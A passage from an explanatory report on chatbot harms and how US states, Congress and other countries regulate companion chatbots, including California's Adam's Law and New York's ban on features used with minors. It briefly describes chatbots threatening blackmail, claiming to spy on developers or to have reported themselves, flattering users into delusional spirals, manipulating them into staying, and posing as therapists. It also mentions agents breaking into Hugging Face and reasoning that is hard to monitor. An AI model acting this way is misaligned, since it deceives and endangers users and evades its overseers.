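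A strange conversation also attracts attention more easily than most other harms, because anyone can post a screenshot of it. If software unfairly rejects a job application, the applicant may never learn that software was involved. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks didn't make people worry less about immediate ones. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiments didn't test whether strange chatbot conversations distract people from either kind of risk.

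McGregor thought the greatest danger to society was treating the chatbot as responsible for its own actions. He advised people to view whatever it produces as the intentional result of the company in charge. "Intentional" is too strong for Bing, but the advice is sound, because a headline about what Sydney wants makes it easy to forget the company that released it.

Even people who care mainly about the larger dangers could be watching for the wrong thing. Bing's failures were obvious because they consisted of words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A serious failure in such a system might produce no alarming text. The first entry in OpenAI's timeline of the July incident is a note from 12 May in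 which an agent asked other agents for a missing file.

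## How are these episodes used in arguments for and against regulation?

Lawmakers began citing chatbot conversations within weeks of Bing's launch. At first nearly all their examples came from people testing a chatbot, but by 2025 they were hearing from parents whose children had died.

### The first letters and complaints

On 21 March 2023 the US senator Michael Bennet (2023) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. He cited conversations in which Bing told Kevin Roose that it loved him, claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, and threatened to blackmail a professor.

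Bennet was mainly concerned about children, and especially about their use of My AI, a chatbot that Snap had just added to Snapchat. Almost 60% of American teenagers used Snapchat. When researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, My AI suggested ways to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. Bennet asked the companies whether they had assessed such harms before release and how many staff worked on them. His letter doesn't describe a real child who had been harmed. A test like this is good evidence of what a chatbot will tell a child, but not of how often children ask it such questions.

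Nine days later the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group in Washington, complained about GPT-4 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The complaint was part of a coordinated effort with European groups, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023). In *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), CAIDP asked the commission to halt further commercial deployment of GPT, require independent assessments and let the public report incidents.

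The FTC can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair. A deceptive practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. An unfair one is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. CAIDP argued that the FTC should treat it as deception when GPT-4 invents facts. It also quoted a former White House adviser's objection to the three dots that ChatGPT displayed while composing a reply, as if a person were typing. On children, it mostly repeated Bennet's examples, which were about Snap's product, and noted that OpenAI had published no details of any child safety checks.

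CAIDP's complaint quotes the pause letter at length and describes it as a call to suspend the deployment of models such as GPT-4. But the letter called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, while CAIDP wanted to stop the sale of GPT-4 itself. CAIDP also acknowledged that existential risk was outside the FTC's legal authority.

On 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee, opened its hearing on AI with a clone of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He said his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs.

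Gary Marcus cited three chatbot cases in his opening statement to senators. One was the death of Pierre, whom he didn't name, and he said only that a language model "seems to have played a role". Another was the advice to the supposed 13-year-old, and the third was a chatbot's false accusation of sexual harassment against a law professor, backed by a newspaper article that didn't exist. None of the three cases involved Bing. Marcus asked for safety evaluations similar to clinical trials before companies release a system widely.

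Blumenthal also worried that ChatGPT would answer questions about drug interactions. Two years later Sam Nelson died after asking it one.

### When parents began to testify

In April 2025, six months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, two senators wrote to the company and the makers of Chai and Replika. *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (Office of Senator Welch, 2025) quotes their concern about "recent reports of self-harm".

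That August, Reuters revealed that Meta's rules allowed romantic conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the 2023 hearing, opened an investigation. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* reports that 44 state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, also wrote to Meta, OpenAI and other companies.

In September 2025, Garcia and other parents testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Child safety vs privacy* (2026), she asked for "proper age verification" to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, which she thought would save many lives. The following month, Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, cosponsored by Blumenthal. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require their makers to verify users' ages, which is close to Garcia's request.

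In December the attorneys general sent a second letter, which demanded that developers adopt policies to counteract outputs that encourage delusions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). This demand went beyond child safety, since delusional spirals also affect adults, such as Allan Brooks. The letters have some force because attorneys general can sue under existing consumer law. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general became the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state.

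### What the critics concede

Alex Ambrose (2026) sets out much of the case against the new bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. She opposes universal age checks, bans for minors, and limits on flattery, but writes that child suicides, shootings and radicalisation show "a clear need for effective chatbot regulations" to protect children.

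ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. OpenAI and Character.AI aren't on the list, though it includes an anonymous donor. The funding is a good reason to check the report's arguments, particularly where it recommends self-regulation. However, the report's main proposal would put a new legal duty on makers of operating systems, including Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft.

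Both sides tend to cite the cases with fewer caveats than the evidence warrants. Ambrose refers to "documented legal cases" in which children took their lives partly because of unhealthy relationships with chatbots, but no court has made such a finding. An academic paper on companies' responsibility, discussed below, says Jaswant Singh Chail tried to break into the Queen's room, but he surrendered in the castle grounds.

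### Deception

One argument for regulation is that chatbots mislead people about what they are talking to. This argument holds only if reasonable users come to believe something false and that belief affects what they do. IBM's Christina Montgomery accepted the principle at the 2023 hearing, where she said nobody should be "tricked into interacting with an AI system".

Many users already know they are talking to a machine, though. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), the philosophers Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that people engage with chatbots much as they do with characters in novels, through make-believe. They quote a woman who had set up ChatGPT as her boyfriend. She didn't believe he was real, but said "the effects that he has on my life are real".

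If they are right, telling such a user that the chatbot is a machine will have little effect. Yet nearly every chatbot bill requires this notice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of US bills. Ambrose, who mostly wants lighter rules, expects people to click past such notices as they do with cookie banners. The Leuven academics wanted stronger rules, but they too thought labels were inadequate.

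The argument is much stronger against specific false statements. Brooks knew that ChatGPT was a program, but when it told him it had reported itself to OpenAI, he had no way of knowing that it couldn't. False claims to be a licensed therapist are similar. Pennsylvania announced a lawsuit against Character.AI over such a claim in May 2026, and Ambrose supports clear standards for AI that provides professional services.

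### Defective products

The families who sue argue that a chatbot is a product, that its maker could have designed it more safely, and that its unsafe design caused harm. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups wrote a model bill that would settle the first point by classifying chatbots as products, and would also set standards for liability. Bloomberg Government reports that more than 70 organisations endorsed the bill and that lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont introduced versions of it.

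Critics can reply that rare tragedies are a poor basis for general rules, because a rule written for the worst case changes the product for everyone else. Small delays also add up. A compulsory notice that took five seconds a week from each of 900 million users would take 1.25 million hours a week in total.

But a defect should be fixed if the repair is worth its cost, even if the defect rarely causes harm. Carmakers, for example, recall cars for faults that injure very few drivers. The objection is also weak against rules that apply only when a user seems to be in danger, since these barely affect other users. Ambrose herself supports requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

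Almost every bill advancing in early 2026 included some protocol for detecting and responding to harm. The Future of Privacy Forum found that none would have required a chatbot to end a risky conversation automatically or limited the length of a session. Crisis referral has the fewest opponents, but Adam Raine's case suggests it may do too little when the danger is greatest.

Free speech is a harder objection to answer. A state can call a chatbot a product, but that doesn't decide whether the US Constitution protects its output, and courts have yet to settle the question. Requiring a company to repeat a notice during a conversation, or to report how often users mention suicide, could also count as compelled speech.

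### Children

The argument for special protection of minors has three premises: minors are more easily harmed than adults, a rule for minors does not restrict adults, and companies can tell who is a minor.

Bennet defended the first by describing young people as more impressionable and impulsive. According to the open letter published by Psychiatric Times, the harm might happen because children learn empathy and compromise from the friction of real relationships, and a companion that always agrees gives them no practice. This is plausible, but it concerns years of development, and the longest study described earlier followed users for only about a year. The letter's proposals include a ban on companions for under-18s, independent testing before launch and, for any general chatbot open to minors, limits such as turning long-term memory off by default.

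The third premise raises the most problems, because a company can't identify minors without checking adults too. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, warns that a store of uploaded identity documents would attract hackers. It also reports that use of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose by up to 1,400% after Britain introduced age checks. Ambrose adds that some adults have no government ID.

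Other forms of age assurance (establishing or estimating whether someone is a minor) are less intrusive. ChatGPT's age prediction asks for a selfie only when an adult disputes the result. Ambrose cites a 99.3% success rate for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces. At that rate, the software would still miss seven in every thousand teenagers, and the figure doesn't measure how many adults it mistakes for children.

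Ambrose would prefer a "child flag". A parent would enter the child's age once when setting up a phone, and the phone would signal to every app and website that its user was a minor. Unlike the parental controls inside ChatGPT, this would cover apps the parent had never heard of. But the flag only helps if the law specifies what an app must do when it receives one. Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over when Sewell Setzer started using it, so a flag alone wouldn't have kept him out.

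Some critics would rather regulate how chatbots behave towards minors than who may use them. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, favours the SAFE BOTs Act over the GUARD Act for this reason.

A ban could also take help away from isolated teenagers. Ambrose notes that a chatbot is available at night, that a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and that some young people can't safely discuss their sexuality at home. She also warns that letting parents read the conversations would endanger some of these children. This objection is serious, but little evidence supports it. The Therabot trial showed a benefit for supervised adults, whose situation is very different from that of a 14-year-old alone with a fictional girlfriend. The GUARD Act also targets companion chatbots, so a teenager might still be able to ask a general assistant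 for advice. How many assistants the act would cover depends on how courts read its definition of a companion.

### Design that keeps people talking

One argument for regulation is that companies profit when people keep using chatbots, so they add features that hold people longer than they would otherwise choose, which harms them. In its summary of the CHATBOT Act, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) blames "rewards, nudges, and notifications" for keeping children hooked. The bill would let parents limit such features.

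De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on farewells supports the second premise, since manipulative replies kept people talking after they tried to leave. The third premise has weaker support, because nobody has shown that a few extra minutes of conversation harm anyone.

Ambrose objects to the word "addiction", which she says research doesn't support. She also criticizes the comparison with cigarettes, arguing that all cigarettes harm children while chatbots differ from one another. That criticism is fair, but a design can manipulate people without addicting them. She accepts that some designs manipulate children, such as a companion that acts sad when a child fails to log in, and she thinks parents should control those features.

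Her defence of flattery is much less convincing. She cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer flattering models even when the models give bad advice, and treats this as a reason to leave flattery alone. But users can't be relied on to reject bad advice if they enjoy getting it, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

She also cites Anthropic's finding that only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. At that rate, someone who asks 20 questions a day gets nearly two flattering answers. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, flattery in 10% of rounds was enough to make delusional spirals significantly more common. The two figures measure different things, but a 9% rate isn't obviously safe.

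Ambrose's argument is stronger when she discusses the wording of the bills. A New York bill would ban chatbots whose outputs "prioritize flattery or sycophancy", and a California bill would ban "excessively sycophantic" replies. A judge would have to decide when politeness becomes excessive, and the state would be regulating what a chatbot may express. Rules about features avoid much of this problem. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits rewards given at unpredictable intervals to encourage use, and an inspector could check for those without judging what the chatbot says.

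### Whether companies will act unless someone makes them

Supporters of regulation often compare chatbots with social media. Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argues that only codified rules will change the whole industry. The premise is that a company that prioritizes safety can lose customers to a careless one. Yoshua Bengio also said, in an interview quoted in CAIDP's complaint, that regulation would keep companies from being rewarded for taking risks with the public's well-being.

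OpenAI's behaviour in the late summer of 2025 fits this premise quite well. In August the company changed GPT-5 after users complained that it was cold. Later that month it came under the opposite pressure when the Raines sued, alleging that the chatbot's warmth had encouraged their son's suicide. On 16 September OpenAI promised to put teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) recounts.

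The company acted without a new law, as Character.AI did when it closed its open-ended chats to minors. Critics of regulation can reasonably take this as a sign that lawsuits and publicity are enough. But a lawsuit starts only after someone has been harmed, and it puts little pressure on companies that haven't been sued yet.

Companies also try to influence the rules. OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly backed a California ballot initiative on protections for minors. Critics saw the initiative as a way to avoid stricter state requirements.

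Developers' main practical complaint is that the rules may differ from state to state. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, 53% of them introduced by Democrats and 46% by Republicans. It counted 11 ways of defining a chatbot. Some differences would be easy to handle. If one state requires a reminder every three hours and another every 30 minutes, a company can send one every 30 minutes everywhere. Conflicting definitions would be more expensive, because a tutoring program could count as a companion in one state but not in another, and a small developer would need a lawyer to determine which states' rules apply.

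Most bills never become law, so counting them exaggerates the patchwork of state laws. Five states passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025. A patchwork is also a reason to pass one national law rather than none. The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, which includes chatbot provisions, in June 2026.

### Are the companies morally responsible?

A company could be morally to blame for a death even if no court held it liable. Voinea and colleagues examine this moral blame by comparing chatbots with older kinds of fiction. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of more suicides among young men that resembled the hero's. Goethe had complete control over the text while writing it, but he couldn't watch his readers or change the copies they owned.

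A video game developer shares control of the story with the players, but can monitor them and release updates. A chatbot company has less control over the story than a game developer, because the user and the model write it together. But the company chooses the chatbot's initial personality, limits the subjects it discusses, can see how people use it, and can change it quickly. Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms, even though they can't control every output. They add that companies design chatbots in ways that blur the line between fiction and reality.

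This is a good answer to the defence that nobody could have predicted a particular reply. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open is responsible for the attack even if he couldn't predict whom the tiger would bite. It also means that companies have become more responsible over time. Chai's founder could perhaps have claimed in March 2023 that Pierre's death was unforeseeable, but two years later no company could plausibly claim that about the death of a suicidal user.

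However, the argument starts from cases in which chatbot use led to harm, and whether it did is disputed in most of the lawsuits. Voinea and colleagues quote the opposing view that blaming AI companies is "a moral panic based on shaky evidence". Someone who holds that view could accept everything Voinea and colleagues say about control and still deny that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Another problem is that their reasoning makes monitoring a source of responsibility. A company that reads more conversations can prevent more harm, but its users lose the privacy that led many of them to confide in a chatbot.

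### Why the bills don't ask for what the experts asked for

The Future of Privacy Forum sorts the common provisions of the 2026 bills into six groups: transparency, age assurance, content safety, professional licensing, data protection, and liability. These provisions overlap only partly with the requests in the 2023 open letters.

| Request in 2023 | Nearest provision in the 2026 chatbot bills |
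|---|---|
| Halt training of models above GPT-4 (pause letter) | None |
| Safety rules audited by outside experts (pause letter) | Some bills require public reports on safety protocols or incidents |
| New authorities dedicated to AI (pause letter) | Most bills rely on state attorneys general |
| Liability for harm caused by AI (pause letter) | Common, and some bills let individuals sue |
| Protection from manipulation that goes beyond labels (Leuven letter) | Labels in nearly every bill, limits on emotional manipulation in a growing number |
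| Priority for preventing extinction (Statement on AI Risk) | None |

Part of the explanation is legal. States have long had the power to regulate consumer products and license therapists, and they can extend it to chatbots fairly easily. But a single state can't organise a worldwide pause, and the FTC's authority over unfair business practices doesn't cover the risk of extinction. The Statement on AI Risk also didn't propose a law for legislators to draft.

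The lawsuits gave legislators a list of specific failings. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the bills closely mirror the families' complaints about emotional dependency and missing age checks and parental controls. Parents could tell senators what had happened to their own children, while nobody can give such testimony about a future catastrophe. Protecting children also appeals to both parties.

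Legislators have also addressed the larger risks, usually in separate bills. In September 2025, for example, California passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The two kinds of rule address different harms. A pause in training wouldn't have helped Pierre, and a notice that the user is talking to a machine wouldn't have protected Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in.

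## What do laws and regulators now require of chatbots?

In the United States, most of the new rules come from the states. By the start of September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, but only those of California, Hawaii and New York were in force. California and New York have since passed second, much stricter laws, which start to apply in 2027.

### California's first law

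Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

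The law has three main parts:

- If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator has to say clearly that it isn't.
- The operator can't offer the chatbot at all without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring suicidal users to a crisis line.
- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it has to tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

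From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The third part depends on what the operator knows about a user's age, so a company that never asks could avoid most of the duties towards minors. California's second law addresses this gap first.

### Adam's Law

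Newsom signed SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The name presumably refers to Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, note that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it probably covers some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions.

**Age assurance.** An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the age will mostly come from the phone. Another California law requires operating systems to collect the user's age at account setup and pass each app an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. This is close to the "child flag" that Ambrose proposed. In a web browser, where there may be no such signal, operators will have to follow regulations that the state attorney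 general is writing for social media. The draft allows face scans, identity documents and cryptographic checks, but not a user's own statement of their age. This is oddly inconsistent with the approach for apps, since the phone's signal depends on the age somebody typed in at setup.

Under the law, a company that bars minors must explain publicly how it checks ages but has few other duties. The remaining requirements apply to companies that allow minors, and most take effect on 1 July 2027.

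**Risk assessments.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), the assessment must summarise the test results and describe the methods. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. After the assessment, the operator must take measures against the risks it found.

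A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would arguably have qualified. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, and an assessment of psychological harm might have led to one. But the update might also have passed that assessment, as it passed the company's other tests.

**Audits.** An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later, and every two years after that. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and posts a shorter one online. The full report stays confidential, though the attorney general can demand it for cause. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably covers most companies that specialise in companion chatbots, since they are far smaller than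 OpenAI or Google.

**Crisis protocol.** The chatbot must refer a child in crisis to a hotline or text line. If the operator decides there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must also connect the child directly to a crisis line, notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless that would put the child in serious danger), or both. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records, which will be useful to families who sue, for at least three years.

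**Default settings.** Unless a parent changes them, a child's account has these settings:

- no memory carried over from earlier conversations
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day

If no parent has linked an account, nobody can change these time limits. They depart from the bills that were advancing in early 2026, none of which limited the length of a session.

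Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing a long list of things with children, including claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, and using praise "disproportionate to the context". Many items on the list match conduct described in the lawsuits and the studies of companion apps.

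Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company $50 million. A harmed child or their parents can also sue, but only over direct protections such as the crisis protocol and the default settings, not over a skipped audit.

Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the reminder every three hours. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties do not start until July. Going by the text of these two laws alone, California would require fewer protections for minors in the first half of 2027 than it does now.

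In 2025 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), it would have prohibited offering a companion chatbot to children if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Since no developer can list a model's replies in advance, the bill might have amounted to a ban on companion chatbots for children.

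### New York's list of unsafe features

New York's first chatbot law, part of its 2025 budget, requires a crisis protocol and a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. The reminder must appear at least once a day and during chats of more than three hours, according to the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law, S 9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

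California mostly tells companies to assess and manage risks, while New York bans specific features. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve. A chatbot may not, with a minor:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals
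- flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago.

The other six cover deceiving minors about the chatbot's nature, promoting self-harm or drug use, encouraging secrecy, putting engagement ahead of safety, sexual content, and any further companionship-simulating features the attorney general adds by regulation.

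This law covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation with "ongoing, adaptive responses", although news reports describe it as a law on companion chatbots. A homework helper is exempt only if it can't talk about anything else, so the law would cover ChatGPT even when a teenager uses it only for algebra.

An operator may provide the listed features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know the user to be a minor. Without age checks, a company has to remove the features for everyone, including adults. Companies that check ages must offer more than one method, including one that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the data afterwards. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

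The first item on the list would clearly have covered the Daenerys character that Sewell Setzer talked to. Other items are harder to apply. Telling a 15-year-old that her essay is good might count as flattery, and saying that one of two essays is better might count as a personal opinion. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). But Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law the country's strongest on children's AI safety.

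The memory rule could work against the law's purpose. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday evening that she wants to die, and on Tuesday evening asks it something ambiguous. Read literally, the law forbids the chatbot to use what she said on Monday. California's definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety, but New York's law has no such exception. New York's attorney general can write rules under the law and may be able to fix this.

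At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. The governor said a chatbot had been "actively encouraging him to end his own life" (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). No court has yet made such a finding about any chatbot.

### The other states

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November, most of which won't become law. The tracker's late-summer edition (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, and the new California and New York laws bring the total to at least 18 in the same 15 states.

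Twelve states have laws on companion chatbots, and Maine, New Hampshire and Utah have narrower chatbot laws, which makes 15. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), at least eight states have separate laws on mental health chatbots, and five of those states (Delaware, Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Vermont) aren't among the 15. So at least 20 states have some law aimed at chatbots or at their use in therapy.

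The table covers the twelve states with companion chatbot laws and includes the two new laws that start in 2027. Its sources are Tobey and colleagues, Gluck and Fryc, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| Duty | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is an AI | All 12 | In Washington a chatbot may not claim to be human to any user. Several states forbid this only with minors. |
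| Repeat the notice every three hours | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island, Washington; for minors only in Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and, until the repeal, California | Minors get it hourly in Connecticut, Hawaii, Washington and, by Gluck and Fryc's reading, Georgia. |
| Detect suicidal statements and refer users to help | All 12 | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when the signs are repeated or severe. Georgia and Washington include eating disorders. |
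| Extra protection for minors | All except Rhode Island | Usually covers sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for long use. |
| Determine or estimate users' ages | California, Colorado, Georgia, New York | Georgia requires it only in proportion to the risk of access to sexual content. |
| Limit flattery | California, New York, Washington | California's and New York's limits are meant for minors. |
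| Don't pose as a licensed professional | Several | Colorado includes dietitians and lawyers. |
| Independent audit | California | Large companies first. |

Connecticut's law is the outlier. It bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Newsom vetoed roughly the same rule. It is unclear whether companies will redesign their chatbots or stop offering them to teenagers in the state.

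Oregon has the most demanding crisis rule for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing a helpline number. The company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next. The rule seems designed for cases like Adam Raine's.

More laws may follow. Michigan's Senate passed an age-check bill, SB 760, in April, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and the bill was still pending in November. Pennsylvania's House passed a bill on children's chatbots in September, although a senior Republican called it invasive, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026). Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill. Technology companies are also trying to shape the wording of these laws, and have sought safety rules that exempt some of their key products,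 according to McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). Because definitions vary so much, an exemption can matter more than any of the duties in the table.

### Congress and the attempts to override the states

None of the four main federal bills had become law when New York acted at the end of October:

- The KIDS Act passed the House in June. Its chatbot provisions include a three-hourly reminder for all users that the chatbot isn't human.
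- The CHATBOT Act, from the Republican senator Ted Cruz, had passed a Senate committee by late summer. It concentrates on parental controls.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act, from the Democratic senator Edward Markey, had also passed a committee. It would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human, among other things.
- The GUARD Act, Hawley's proposed ban on companion chatbots for minors, wasn't among the three federal bills that Gluck and Fryc were tracking.

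Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them at the federal level. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but only Congress or a federal court can cancel one, according to the law firm Baker Botts, so the state laws remain enforceable in the meantime. Trump's order also exempted child safety laws from the national legislation it called for, so the chatbot laws are an unlikely first target. Protections for adults, such as New York's reminders for all users, look more exposed.

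### Enforcement under older laws

Regulators can already act against chatbots under existing laws, such as privacy law. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from processing Italians' data in February 2023, partly because the app had no working age check. In 2025 it fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for handling users' data and had still not fixed its age checks. Privacy law let the authority act quickly but gave it little control over how the product changed. It had no power to design a better companion, and Luka responded by withdrawing a feature that some users were deeply attached to.

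In the United States, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry isn't a finding against any of them. Its questions closely resemble those that Senator Bennet put to several of the same companies in 2023, but the companies had to answer the FTC.

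Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed in October. The eight allege that ChatGPT broke their states' consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News. OpenAI denies responsibility in private lawsuits that make similar claims, and no court has ruled on the states' allegations.

These suits could succeed where a family's suit fails. Parents suing for wrongful death have to show that the chatbot helped cause a particular death. A state suing over deception generally has to show that the company misled consumers about something that mattered. It can use the company's own statements and documents to do so. The remedy is also different, because a court could order OpenAI to change the product.

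### Europe, China, Britain and Australia

The European Union's AI Act has two rules that apply directly to chatbots. One, Article 50, has applied since August 2026 and requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. This rule is similar to the first part of SB 243. The Leuven academics argued in 2023 that such labels would not be enough.

Article 5 is potentially far stronger. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit someone's age or disability, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But a regulator would have to prove each element. De Freitas and colleagues judged the companion apps' farewell messages manipulative, and the messages did change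 what people did, but keeping somebody talking for another minute or so is hardly significant harm. To show such harm, a regulator would probably need evidence about long-term users, which that experiment couldn't supply.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to watch for signs of dependence. If a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact. None of the twelve American state laws requires a human to take over. Human takeover is the most direct response to a user who closes the helpline message and carries on, but it also means that the company has people ready to read private conversations.

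Parliament wrote Britain's 2023 Online Safety Act with social media and search engines in mind. It covers a chatbot that searches the web or lets users share what it produces, but a chatbot that only talks to one person at a time can fall outside much of it. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

Australia acted sooner by using industry codes, which its online safety regulator can enforce with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Since March 2026 the codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children, using age assurance where the risk is high enough to justify it.

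### Do the reminders work?

Lawmakers have adopted few requirements as widely as the reminder that a chatbot isn't human, but the evidence for it is some of the weakest. Most users already know they are talking to an AI. Allan Brooks knew it during his 300 hours with ChatGPT, when a notice every three hours could have appeared up to 100 times.

In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, simulated users who knew how the chatbot might flatter them fell into delusional spirals less often, though still too often. That knowledge is much more useful than knowing that the chatbot is a machine, so the result doesn't show that reminders of this fact work. No state in the table requires a notice such as "this chatbot tends to agree with you", which would be closer to what the researchers tested.

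Reminders may also hurt some people. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeatedly telling an isolated person that their confidant isn't human could deepen their distress. Their argument doesn't rest on an experiment, but it is a reason to test the notices before requiring them every hour.

The suggestion to take a break is probably the more useful half of the message, but the chatbot's next reply can undermine it. The farewell experiment showed how well a teasing reply can keep someone who is about to leave. Adam's Law sensibly limits the session and also requires companies to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks.

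### Does crisis referral work?

There is decent evidence that crisis lines help callers. Madelyn Gould and colleagues found in 2007 that suicidal callers to American crisis lines were less intent on dying by the end of the call. The study had no comparison group because it would have been unethical to leave calls unanswered.

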